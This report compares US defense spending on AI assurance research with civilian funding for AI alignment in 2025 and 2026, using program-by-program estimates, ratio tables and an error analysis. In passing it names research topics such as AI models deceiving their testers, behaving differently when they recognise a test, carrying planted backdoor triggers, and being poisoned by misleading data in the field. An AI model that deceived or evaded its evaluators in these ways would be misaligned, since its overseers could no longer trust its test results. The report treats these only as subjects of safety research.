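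Learning during a mission is specific to military use. DARPA argues that periodic retraining is often too slow when an enemy keeps changing tactics, so a system should learn from data it receives in the field. An enemy could then gradually degrade the system by feeding it misleading data. According to the agenda, the benefits of this kind of learning outweigh the risks. An alignment funder could reasonably reject that premise, since a model that keeps changing after its tests is harder to vouch for. But a commercial assistant that learns from its users would have a similar weakness, so the problem isn't purely military.

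Other readers would group the challenges differently. For example, two of the control challenges in the first group resemble ordinary computer security, and moving them to the middle group would leave six in the first. The count also measures topics rather than dollars, and the council could give most of the money to a few challenges.

DARPA's labels are not a reliable way to sort the research. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges in the second cycle and a fourth subject, AI assurance. One of the two assurance challenges is to verify the scientific results of AI systems that exceed human expertise, which closely matches the challenge that DARPA had placed under interpretability a few months earlier. The other is to justify continued trust in a system for a particular mission as conditions change, which is much closer to the Pentagon's usual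 meaning of assurance. A search for "assurance" would find both of these challenges but miss the earlier version of the first.

### Are the methods and threats the same?

The main reason to count assurance money as alignment money is that researchers on both sides study many of the same problems. DARPA's agenda includes several topics that would fit easily into an alignment funder's call for proposals. It covers goal misgeneralization, in which a model that did well in training fails badly in a new situation because it learned the wrong goal. It calls for tests for deception, and for evaluations that still work when a model recognizes that it is being tested. It also treats internal misalignment, a gap between an agent's learned goals and its operators' intent, as a reason not to trust the agent.

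Before the Action Plan came out, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, urged the White House science office and NSF to make AI assurance and security federal research priorities. It named DARPA as an agency whose expertise could contribute. This proposal supports the view that defense and civilian agencies can work on a common research agenda, but it doesn't show that their existing programs do.

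DARPA presents AI Forge as different from commercial research. According to the agenda, the program will complement the companies' work rather than duplicate it, by concentrating on research "unique to national security needs". The launch announcement, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), adds that many of these problems lack immediate commercial applications and are not the main focus of private industry.

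That explanation is only partly convincing, because AI companies already pay for research on interpretability and evaluation. Neglect is more plausible for requirements that few commercial customers have, such as stopping an agent from carrying information between classification levels.

Defense assurance and alignment research also differ in the threats they address. TrojAI's evaluators planted triggers to imitate an attacker, and SABER pays for attacks on battlefield AI. A model that develops the wrong goals during ordinary training has no planted trigger to find. But alignment funders also pay for work on outside attacks, such as the robustness research in Coefficient's technical grants, so excluding all such work would reduce the civilian total too.

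The kind of system being studied matters more. DARPA designed ANSR for autonomous systems that combine learning with explicit rules, and many Pentagon tests concern image classifiers. Showing that a drone obeys a rule about its surroundings may reveal little about a language model that writes code, uses other software and makes long plans. The difference is smaller in newer research, because BENGAL studies language models and AI Forge covers general-purpose models and AI agents.

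### Does a military purpose make it different research?

DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* describes the AI Next money as an investment "to advance AI for national security purposes". Erwin Gianchandani, an assistant director at NSF, said AI Forge would "propel advancements in AI capabilities" for national security and for Americans in general. DARPA also expects the research to speed adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. A funder worried about the pace of AI development might see both effects as drawbacks.

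But companies' alignment research can have the same effects, because work that makes a model safer can also make it easier to sell. If that work still counts as alignment research, military benefits shouldn't automatically disqualify DARPA's.

There is a deeper disagreement about what alignment means. If it means that a system pursues what its developers and users intend, an AI targeting aid that does what its crew wants is aligned. Someone who thinks an aligned system must also respect the interests of everyone it affects would disagree, especially about a weapon. The narrow civilian count uses the first definition, so a fair comparison should apply it to defense research too.

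### Who does the work, and who can read it?

The institutions overlap somewhat. The universities in AI Forge include Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Harvard and MIT. Matthew Marge, who manages the program at DARPA, wants to combine universities' research and students with the leading AI companies' models and computing. Some of these teams could easily include people who also receive alignment grants.

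But a list of universities gives little information about individual researchers, and other defense programs rely on different organizations. For example, SAM Daily lists BAE Systems' information and electronic systems business as the winner of a SABER award. AI Forge allows only US citizens and permanent residents to lead projects. Foreign researchers can fill other roles, but they need government approval before taking part in the pitch stage. Alignment funding as a whole has no comparable nationality rule, and much of it supports researchers in Britain and elsewhere.

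Access to results varies just as much. AI Forge funds fundamental research and expects teams to release their work under permissive open-source licenses, which would let alignment researchers anywhere use it. By contrast, DARPA's SABER solicitation set separate deadlines for requesting a security classification guide and announcing a classified proposal. Even for AI Forge, DARPA asked universities whether they could support classified research, though it described the planned projects as fundamental.

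Research can be secret and still count as alignment research. But secret research can make a particular military system safer without helping anyone else, which is a good reason to give it less weight when comparing contributions to shared knowledge. The same discount would have to apply to the research that AI companies keep private.

### Evidence from grants and papers

A recent university grant is an example of the overlap. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes a five-year, $7.5 million Defense Department award to researchers at five universities. They plan to make AI systems more reliable and transparent by combining machine learning with rule-based reasoning, much as ANSR does. Soheil Feizi's group at the University of Maryland will receive up to $1.4 million, or 19% of the total.

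University researchers will do the work, and they plan to release open-source software and evaluate it on autonomous systems and emergency response. The university setting, public software and uses beyond the military support treating the award as comparable to civilian research, though its subject is still closer to the in-between group than to research on a model's own aims. The award averages $1.5 million a year, so a few dozen like it would noticeably change the defense total, but one award isn't enough to tell how common they are.

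Funding acknowledgements would allow a more systematic test. A researcher could take a random sample of interpretability and robustness papers, record the funders each one lists, then remove those names and ask specialists to sort the papers by subject. The case for counting the money together would be much stronger if the specialists placed defense-funded and philanthropy-funded papers in the same groups at similar rates, and weaker if the defense papers clustered around drones, sensors and attacks.

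Such a sample would still be a poor guide to spending. A paper may list four funders without giving the size of any grant, and company researchers may list none because their employer paid for the work. The sample would also leave out classified papers, so defense research would probably look more open and more like civilian research than it is.

### A rule for the narrow defense count

The test used for AI Forge's challenges also works for the five programs in the fiscal 2025 count. A program's full cost counts if the program studies how general-purpose models behave, including failures that occur without an attacker, and none of it counts if the program is about defending particular military systems. For programs in between, the estimate is half the cost, with a range from zero to the full cost.

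BENGAL counts in full because it studies the biases and other weaknesses of large language models. SABER counts for nothing because its purpose is to attack battlefield AI. The other three programs are harder to place:

- TrojAI assumed an outside attacker, but some of its methods for inspecting models could help with other hidden behavior, and its final report is public.
- AI Quantified resembles ARIA's work on guaranteed-safe AI, which the narrow civilian count includes only in its high estimate.
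- ANSR tries to make autonomous systems trustworthy, but its hybrid designs are quite different from the language models at the center of most alignment research.

| Part of the narrow defense count, fiscal 2025 | Share of the low estimate | Share of the high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| BENGAL, counted in full | 12% | 11% |
| ANSR, AI Quantified and TrojAI, in between | 66% | 60% |
| SABER, left out | 22% | 29% |
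| Comparable share, with half of the middle row | 45% | 41% |

The comparable share is therefore a little over two-fifths. Excluding the in-between programs lowers it to 11% or 12%, and including them in full raises it to between 71% and 78%. The rule doesn't narrow the estimate based only on published figures, because ANSR accounts for all of that money, and anywhere from none to all of it could be comparable.

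Leaving out SABER is a fairly secure decision. Counting all of BENGAL is less certain, because IARPA doesn't publish how much of the program concerns deliberate attacks. The two-fifths figure is weaker still, because the weight of one half is only a convention and most of the programs' costs are estimates. A breakdown of the ANSR and AI Quantified contracts by research task would improve the figure most.

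The same rule gives a higher share, 70%, for AI Forge's 15 challenges, counting eight in full and five as half. This suggests that newer defense research may be closer to alignment than the 2025 programs were, but the mix of awards could differ greatly from the list of topics. Once Riverside Research has signed its subcontracts, a share calculated from their subjects and amounts should replace this one.

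## How do the totals compare, and how far could the comparison be wrong?

Civilian funders spent more on alignment research in 2025 than the US military and intelligence agencies spent on AI assurance research, probably at least four times as much. Total civilian AI safety funding was also at least 3.7 times the middle defense count, which adds the Pentagon's identifiable AI testing budgets to its assurance research.

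Whether the civilian total is larger becomes uncertain only if the defense total includes the testing that contractors and program offices do inside AI programs, because nobody outside the Pentagon knows what that testing costs. If it took about 5% of the $13.4 billion requested for drones and other autonomous systems, the defense total could be larger.

### The totals for 2025

The civilian totals come from adding the estimates for philanthropies, governments and companies.

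| 2025, $ million | Narrow, low | Narrow, high | Wide, low | Wide, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropies | 167 | 233 | 481 | 602 |
| Governments | 10 | 76 | 94 | 164 |
| AI companies | 229 | 2,498 | 295 | 3,617 |
| Total | 406 | 2,807 | 871 | 4,383 |

The next table shows these civilian totals divided by each defense count, so a ratio above 1 means that civilian spending was larger. The lower ratio in each pair uses the low civilian total and the high defense total, and the upper ratio uses the high civilian total and the low defense total. The wide defense count has three rows because it depends on the share of the $13.4 billion that goes to testing AI.

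| Defense count | Defense total, $ million | Ratio to narrow civilian total | Ratio to wide civilian total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 44–95 | 4.3–64 | 9.1–101 |
| Middle | 70–238 | 1.7–40 | 3.7–62 |
| Wide, 1% for testing | 204–372 | 1.1–14 | 2.3–21 |
| Wide, 5% for testing | 740–908 | 0.4–3.8 | 0.96–5.9 |
| Wide, 10% for testing | 1,410–1,578 | 0.3–2.0 | 0.6–3.1 |

Civilian spending is larger in every comparison with the narrow and middle counts, and in both comparisons with the wide count at 1%. With the wide count at 5% and 10%, either side could be larger.

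The most balanced comparisons are between the narrow defense and narrow civilian totals, which both cover research, and between the middle defense and wide civilian totals, which both add testing and other supporting work. The lower ratios for these pairs, 4.3 and 3.7, are more useful than the upper ones because they show how close defense spending could come to civilian funding. The upper ratios depend mostly on spending by AI companies, which makes up 89% of the high narrow total.

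The low defense totals include assumed costs for programs that publish none. Using only published costs would treat several active programs as costing nothing. It would also reduce the narrow count to $19 million and the middle count to $28 million, and raise the upper ratios for the balanced pairs to about 150.

Leaving out the companies, whose spending is the least certain, lowers the ratio to between 1.9 and 7.1 for the two narrow counts and to between 2.4 and 11 for the middle defense and wide civilian counts. Philanthropies and governments alone therefore outspent defense, though by a much smaller margin. Defense could come out ahead only if its middle count is compared with the narrow civilian count. The high estimate for the middle defense count is $238 million, and the low estimate for the narrow civilian count without companies is $177 million.

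Some of the defense research is not comparable to alignment research. Leaving out SABER, which is about attacks on battlefield AI, and counting only half the cost of ANSR, AI Quantified and TrojAI reduces the narrow defense count to between $20 million and $39 million. The lowest ratio then rises from 4.3 to about 10.

### Testing inside AI programs

The wide defense count is the middle count plus *s* × *P*, where *P* is the budget for AI programs and *s* is the share of it that goes to testing. With *P* at $13.4 billion, *s* × *P* is $134 million at a share of 1%, $670 million at 5% and $1.34 billion at 10%. No public document gives the true share.

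Even without knowing *s*, we can calculate how high it would have to be for the two sides to be equal. The simplest version divides the $566 million in philanthropic giving that Manifund lists for 2025 by the $13.4 billion, which gives 4.2%.

That version leaves out the defense money in the middle count, which lowers the break-even share, and the civilian money from governments and companies, which raises it. The full formula subtracts the middle count from the civilian total before dividing by *P*:

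break-even share = (civilian total − middle defense count) ÷ *P*

| Civilian money included | Amount, $ million | Ignoring the middle count | Middle count at $70 million | Middle count at $238 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropies, Manifund's list | 566 | 4.2% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| Philanthropies, central estimate | 508 | 3.8% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| Philanthropies and governments, low | 576 | 4.3% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
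| Philanthropies and governments, high | 766 | 5.7% | 5.2% | 3.9% |
| All three, low | 871 | 6.5% | 6.0% | 4.7% |
| All three, high | 4,383 | 32.7% | 32.2% | 30.9% |

The estimates for all civilian money range from 4.7% to 32.2%. The first answer, 4.2%, happens to be close to the low end because the two omissions partly cancel. Most of the range comes from company spending, so a better estimate of what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI spend on safety would narrow it more than any Pentagon document about the middle count.

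Comparing the wide defense count with the wide civilian count also favors defense. The wide defense count includes routine testing of products the Pentagon buys, such as checking that a drone's classifier can find trucks. AI companies do similar testing when they check that a new model writes working code or answers customers correctly, but the wide civilian count leaves out this testing unless it concerns safety. Including it would raise the break-even share, probably by a lot, because testing products is an ordinary cost of selling them.

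### Why $13.4 billion is a poor base

About 90% of the $13.4 billion in CDO Magazine's breakdown is for vehicles. Some of these vehicles may have little or no AI, and even an AI-guided drone needs non-AI parts such as an airframe, an engine and a radio.

Buying more copies of a drone also increases *P* without requiring many more tests of its AI. Suppose a classifier costs $2 million to test and goes into drones that cost $50,000 each (invented figures). An order for 1,000 drones costs $50 million, so testing the classifier is 4% of the order. If the Pentagon orders 10,000 drones with the same classifier, testing falls to 0.4%, so a single percentage can't be right for both orders.

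Konaev and colleagues found that less than a third of autonomy research funding in fiscal 2018 to 2020 was also for AI, which gives a rough idea of how much of the $13.4 billion for autonomy involves AI. If a third of it does, *P* falls to about $4.5 billion, and testing would have to take 14% to 18% of that to match even the low estimate for all civilian safety funding. If *P* is only the $1.2 billion for software and for connecting the vehicles, testing would have to take 53% to 67%.

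| Base | *P*, $ million | Break-even share against $871 million |
|---|---|---|
| Entire autonomy request | 13,400 | 4.7–6.0% |
| One-third of it | 4,467 | 14–18% |
| Software and integration only | 1,200 | 53–67% |

The middle row's break-even share of 14% seems high for AI testing, but it is hard to rule out without a breakdown of program budgets. In fiscal 2025, separate budget lines for testing made up between 5% and 30% of the combined development and testing budgets for four missile defense programs. But tests in those programs use expensive interceptors and targets, and the $13.4 billion includes purchases as well as development. Both differences suggest a lower share for AI testing.

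The base also changes sharply from year to year. The equivalent request for fiscal 2027 is $54.0 billion, so assuming a fixed 5% share, the estimate for testing would rise from $670 million to $2.7 billion even if the Pentagon planned no additional tests. Most of the increase comes from the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys and develops drones. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, Senator Joni Ernst asked at a May 2026 hearing whether the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons were keeping pace with the group's growth. Emil Michael, the department's research chief, replied that the policy "absolutely needs updating". Spending on testing may also lag behind purchases if the rules do.

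Using the $58.5 billion AI request instead would create a different problem, because most of that money is for computing. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) describes $29.5 billion for secure data centers, supercomputers and graphics processors. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports a separate $4.2 billion line that had no funding in earlier years. Together they come to $33.7 billion, the amount the Pentagon lists as procurement within its $46.0 billion request for AI computing. Both are probably part of that request, so adding them to it would count the same money twice.

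### What the figures show for 2026

The 2026 comparison is weaker because several programs have no figures and many of the largest amounts are only planned. In the narrow defense count, the only published program cost is the $4 million requested for ANSR. The low estimate below adds the low 2025 estimates for AI Quantified, SABER and BENGAL, assuming their costs stayed the same. The high estimate uses the high 2025 estimates for those three programs and adds $10 million for ten hypothetical CLARA awards and $13.7 million for the Army program element that includes counter-AI research. Both estimates assume that TrojAI had ended.

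| 2026, $ million | Low | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow defense | 29 | 93 | One request of $4 million, the rest mostly assumed |
| Middle defense | 46 | 396 | Assumed AI testing costs, some based on enacted budgets |
| Wide civilian, without companies | 699 | 1,891 | Low: known grants and recommendations; high: funders' full plans |

The low middle estimate adds last year's $17.8 million for CDAO's testing tools and guidance. The high estimate uses last year's $62.2 million for the same work and again assumes that 12% of certain test budgets went to AI. The high estimate grew mainly because the budget for Test and Evaluation Science and Technology rose to $1.67 billion. The Department of War attributes $713 million of that to the 2025 reconciliation law. Applying the 12% share adds $208 million, compared with $38 million in 2025, but there is no evidence that AI testing grew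 at the same rate.

Both civilian totals include the British institute's planned budget of $80.4 million and CAISI's $11 million. The low total is 1.8 times the high middle defense count. If Coefficient Giving reaches the $1 billion in commitments it expects, the civilian total becomes $1.17 billion, about three times the high defense figure. These ratios exclude the companies' safety spending, which was probably higher in 2026 than in 2025.

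Funding for alignment research alone also probably exceeds the narrow defense count. Coefficient's grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and an institute for mathematicians total at least $240 million. That is 2.6 times the high defense estimate, though some of the grant money will pay for work in later years.

The $13.4 billion base for the wide defense count is the fiscal 2026 request, so it fits 2026 better than 2025. For the wide count to equal the $1.17 billion in civilian funding, between 5.8% and 8.4% of that base would have to go to assurance. Including the companies in civilian funding would raise that share.

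The fiscal 2027 plan is too uncertain to include in the comparison. The Congressional Research Service puts the research request at $343.7 billion, more than a third of which depends on mandatory funding. Lackey (2026) warned in July, in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, that appropriators were unenthusiastic about the reconciliation bill the plan needs. Lackey's firm sells AI software to the military, so it has a stake in the funding.

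### Which errors could change the answer?

The low estimate of the wide civilian total is 3.7 times the high estimate of the middle defense count. The table ranks the sources of error by how much each could change this ratio. A factor of 2 means the error could halve or double the ratio. Each factor comes from testing one assumption, and larger errors are possible.

| Source of error | Assumption tested | Factor | Could it reverse the result alone? |
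|---|---|---|---|
| Testing inside AI programs | 0% or 10% of $13.4 billion | 6.6 | Yes |
| Definitions | Narrow or broader count on each side | 5.4 | No, if the low company estimate is included |
| Company spending | Low or high estimate | 4.8 | No |
| Omitted laboratories and test ranges | Modest shares for AI assurance | 1.7 | No |
| Classified money | Same share as unclassified research | 1.3 | Only if the share is far higher |
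| Requests and commitments instead of payments | Three-year grants paid evenly | 1.2 | No |
| Double counting | All possible overlap between two donors' advisers | 1.1 | No |
| Mismatched years | Coefficient's giving moved to the fiscal year | 1.1 | No |

Comparing a broad count of one kind of funding with a narrow count of the other can mislead. The low estimate of civilian funding is 9.1 times the high estimate of defense spending when civilian funding is defined widely and defense spending narrowly, but 1.7 times when civilian funding is defined narrowly and defense spending by the middle definition. Civilian funding is larger in both cases, as long as company research is included.

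A much looser definition would count all of DARPA's AI research as assurance. Granted AI puts that research at $314 million for fiscal 2025, still less than the $406 million low estimate for alignment research. But the figure is doubtful, because Granted AI lists AI Forge among the programs it covers, and DARPA did not launch that program until June 2026.

Company spending greatly affects the size of the gap, but civilian funding is larger even without it. Using the high estimate of company spending raises the low end of the wide civilian total from $871 million to $4.2 billion. Excluding company spending lowers it to $576 million, which is still more than twice the high end of the middle defense count.

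A more serious problem is that the defense count omits the armed services' laboratories. The services spent about $1.43 billion a year on AI research in fiscal 2018 to 2020, according to Georgetown's component figures. If 3.8% of that went to assurance, the same as the share of AI components that mention trust, it would add $55 million. The share would have to be 22% for the high narrow defense count to match the low narrow civilian total. The laboratories' AI budgets may have grown since 2020, which would lower the required share.

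Funding shares at the civilian National Science Foundation (NSF) provide another check on the narrow defense count. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* found that about 6% of NSF's AI funding went to robustness and about 2% to interpretability. Applying the combined 8% to Georgetown's total for DARPA and the services gives $157 million a year. That is well above the narrow count's high estimate of $95 million, so the count may be too low. But the low estimate for civilian alignment research is still 2.6 times the $157 million figure.

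The effect of classified spending is harder to test. The Department of War lists $35.3 billion for classified programs in fiscal 2025, about a quarter of its research budget. The high narrow defense count is 0.09% of the unclassified remainder, and the same share of classified spending would add $31 million. To reverse the narrow result, classified programs would have to spend 0.9% on AI assurance, ten times the unclassified share. For the middle count, the share would have to be about eight times as high. This is possible because some of the most sensitive AI systems are likely to be classified, but there is no public evidence of such a concentration. Federal totals for AI research don't help because they exclude classified programs, according to Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis*.

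Requests can be too high or too low. The Pentagon requested $268.7 million for Test and Evaluation Science and Technology in fiscal 2025, according to HigherGov's *Test & Evaluation Science & Technology*, and the program received $304.6 million, 13% more. For fiscal 2026, it requested $179.1 billion for all research and development, and the latest total is $210.4 billion. Much of that later total comes from the reconciliation law, so the difference is weak evidence of how accurate an ordinary request is. Even a 20% error in the high middle defense count would be less than $50 million.

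Philanthropic commitments can differ much more from actual payments. Manifund cites a September 2026 report that the OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programs but had paid out nearly $200 million. Coefficient's multi-year grants also make its commitments differ from its payments in a given year. If all its grants from 2023 to 2025 covered three years and were paid out evenly, it would have paid about $188 million in 2025, rather than the $324 million counted in the low estimate. The ratio would then fall from 3.7 to 3.1.

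The possible error from double counting is easier to bound. Longview and Coefficient may both count some gifts from the same donors, but removing Longview's full $60 million lowers the ratio only to 3.4. Granted AI's *The AI Alignment Funding Boom* lists the Alignment Project's entire £27 million under the UK institute, and the totals do not count it again in a separate row.

Mixing calendar and fiscal years has a similarly small effect. Fiscal 2025 includes the last quarter of 2024, when Coefficient was giving less. If its grants were spread evenly through each year, counting them by fiscal year would lower its 2025 total from $351 million to about $305 million. Comparing fiscal 2027 defense requests with 2025 grants would be a much bigger mistake, because defense requests and civilian funding have both grown rapidly.

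Including foreign funders doesn't explain the result either. Without the British government's money, Macroscopic's giving and Jaan Tallinn's grants through SFF, the low estimate of the wide civilian total is $723 million, three times the high estimate of the middle defense count. The $723 million is only a rough American total, since some foreign donors give through American organizations.

Adding several kinds of omitted defense spending could make the two sides nearly equal, even without the testing inside AI programs. The high narrow defense count rises to $199 million after adding the laboratories' assumed $55 million and then increasing the result to allow for classified research. The low civilian total for alignment research is twice that amount with the companies included and slightly less than it without them. The high middle defense count rises to $553 million with the same adjustments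 plus $124 million for AI work at the test ranges. That is almost equal to the low wide civilian total without companies and about two-thirds of the total with them.

We can therefore be fairly confident that civilian spending on alignment research exceeds defense spending on it, if companies' own research counts. Without that research, the conclusion depends on several unpublished defense costs. The wider comparison will remain unsettled until somebody can separate AI testing from the rest of the Pentagon's program budgets.

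### Earlier comparisons

There seems to be no published comparison of total defense spending on AI assurance with total civilian funding for AI safety. The closest is EA Crux Project's *Safety Research Allocation Model*, which lists DARPA among government funders and has a separate table of philanthropies. The philanthropies' giving adds up to $75 million to $130 million a year, at most about a quarter of the $508 million estimated for 2025. The total is low mainly because the table lists Coefficient, under its former name Open Philanthropy, at only $50 million to $80 million a year.

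The model also lists the National Science Foundation's Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace program, at $20 million to $40 million a year. The program's name suggests cybersecurity in general, so counting all of it would mean using a looser definition than the civilian counts above. Using the model's philanthropic figures would bring the defense and civilian totals much closer together, and the high middle defense count would be larger than the civilian one.

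*An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, an older tally, puts total funding at $189 million, including $30 million from AI companies and $5 million from the National Science Foundation. It has no row for defense, and it limits AI safety to research on reducing risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks, so it would exclude much defense assurance. The $189 million is about twice the high narrow defense count for 2025 but less than the high middle count. This report's result differs because philanthropic giving has grown since then and because its estimate of company spending is much higher.

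The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) found that the US had announced less for its safety institute than Britain, the European Union, Canada or Singapore, with at most $10 million authorized for fiscal 2024 and 2025. It covered only civilian institutes, so it does not contradict the comparison in this report. Adding the middle defense count for fiscal 2025 to CAISI's budget would bring American government spending to between $76 million and $249 million, which could be less or more than the British institute's $88 million. Most of the American total would pay for testing and research for the military instead of independent tests of commercial models.
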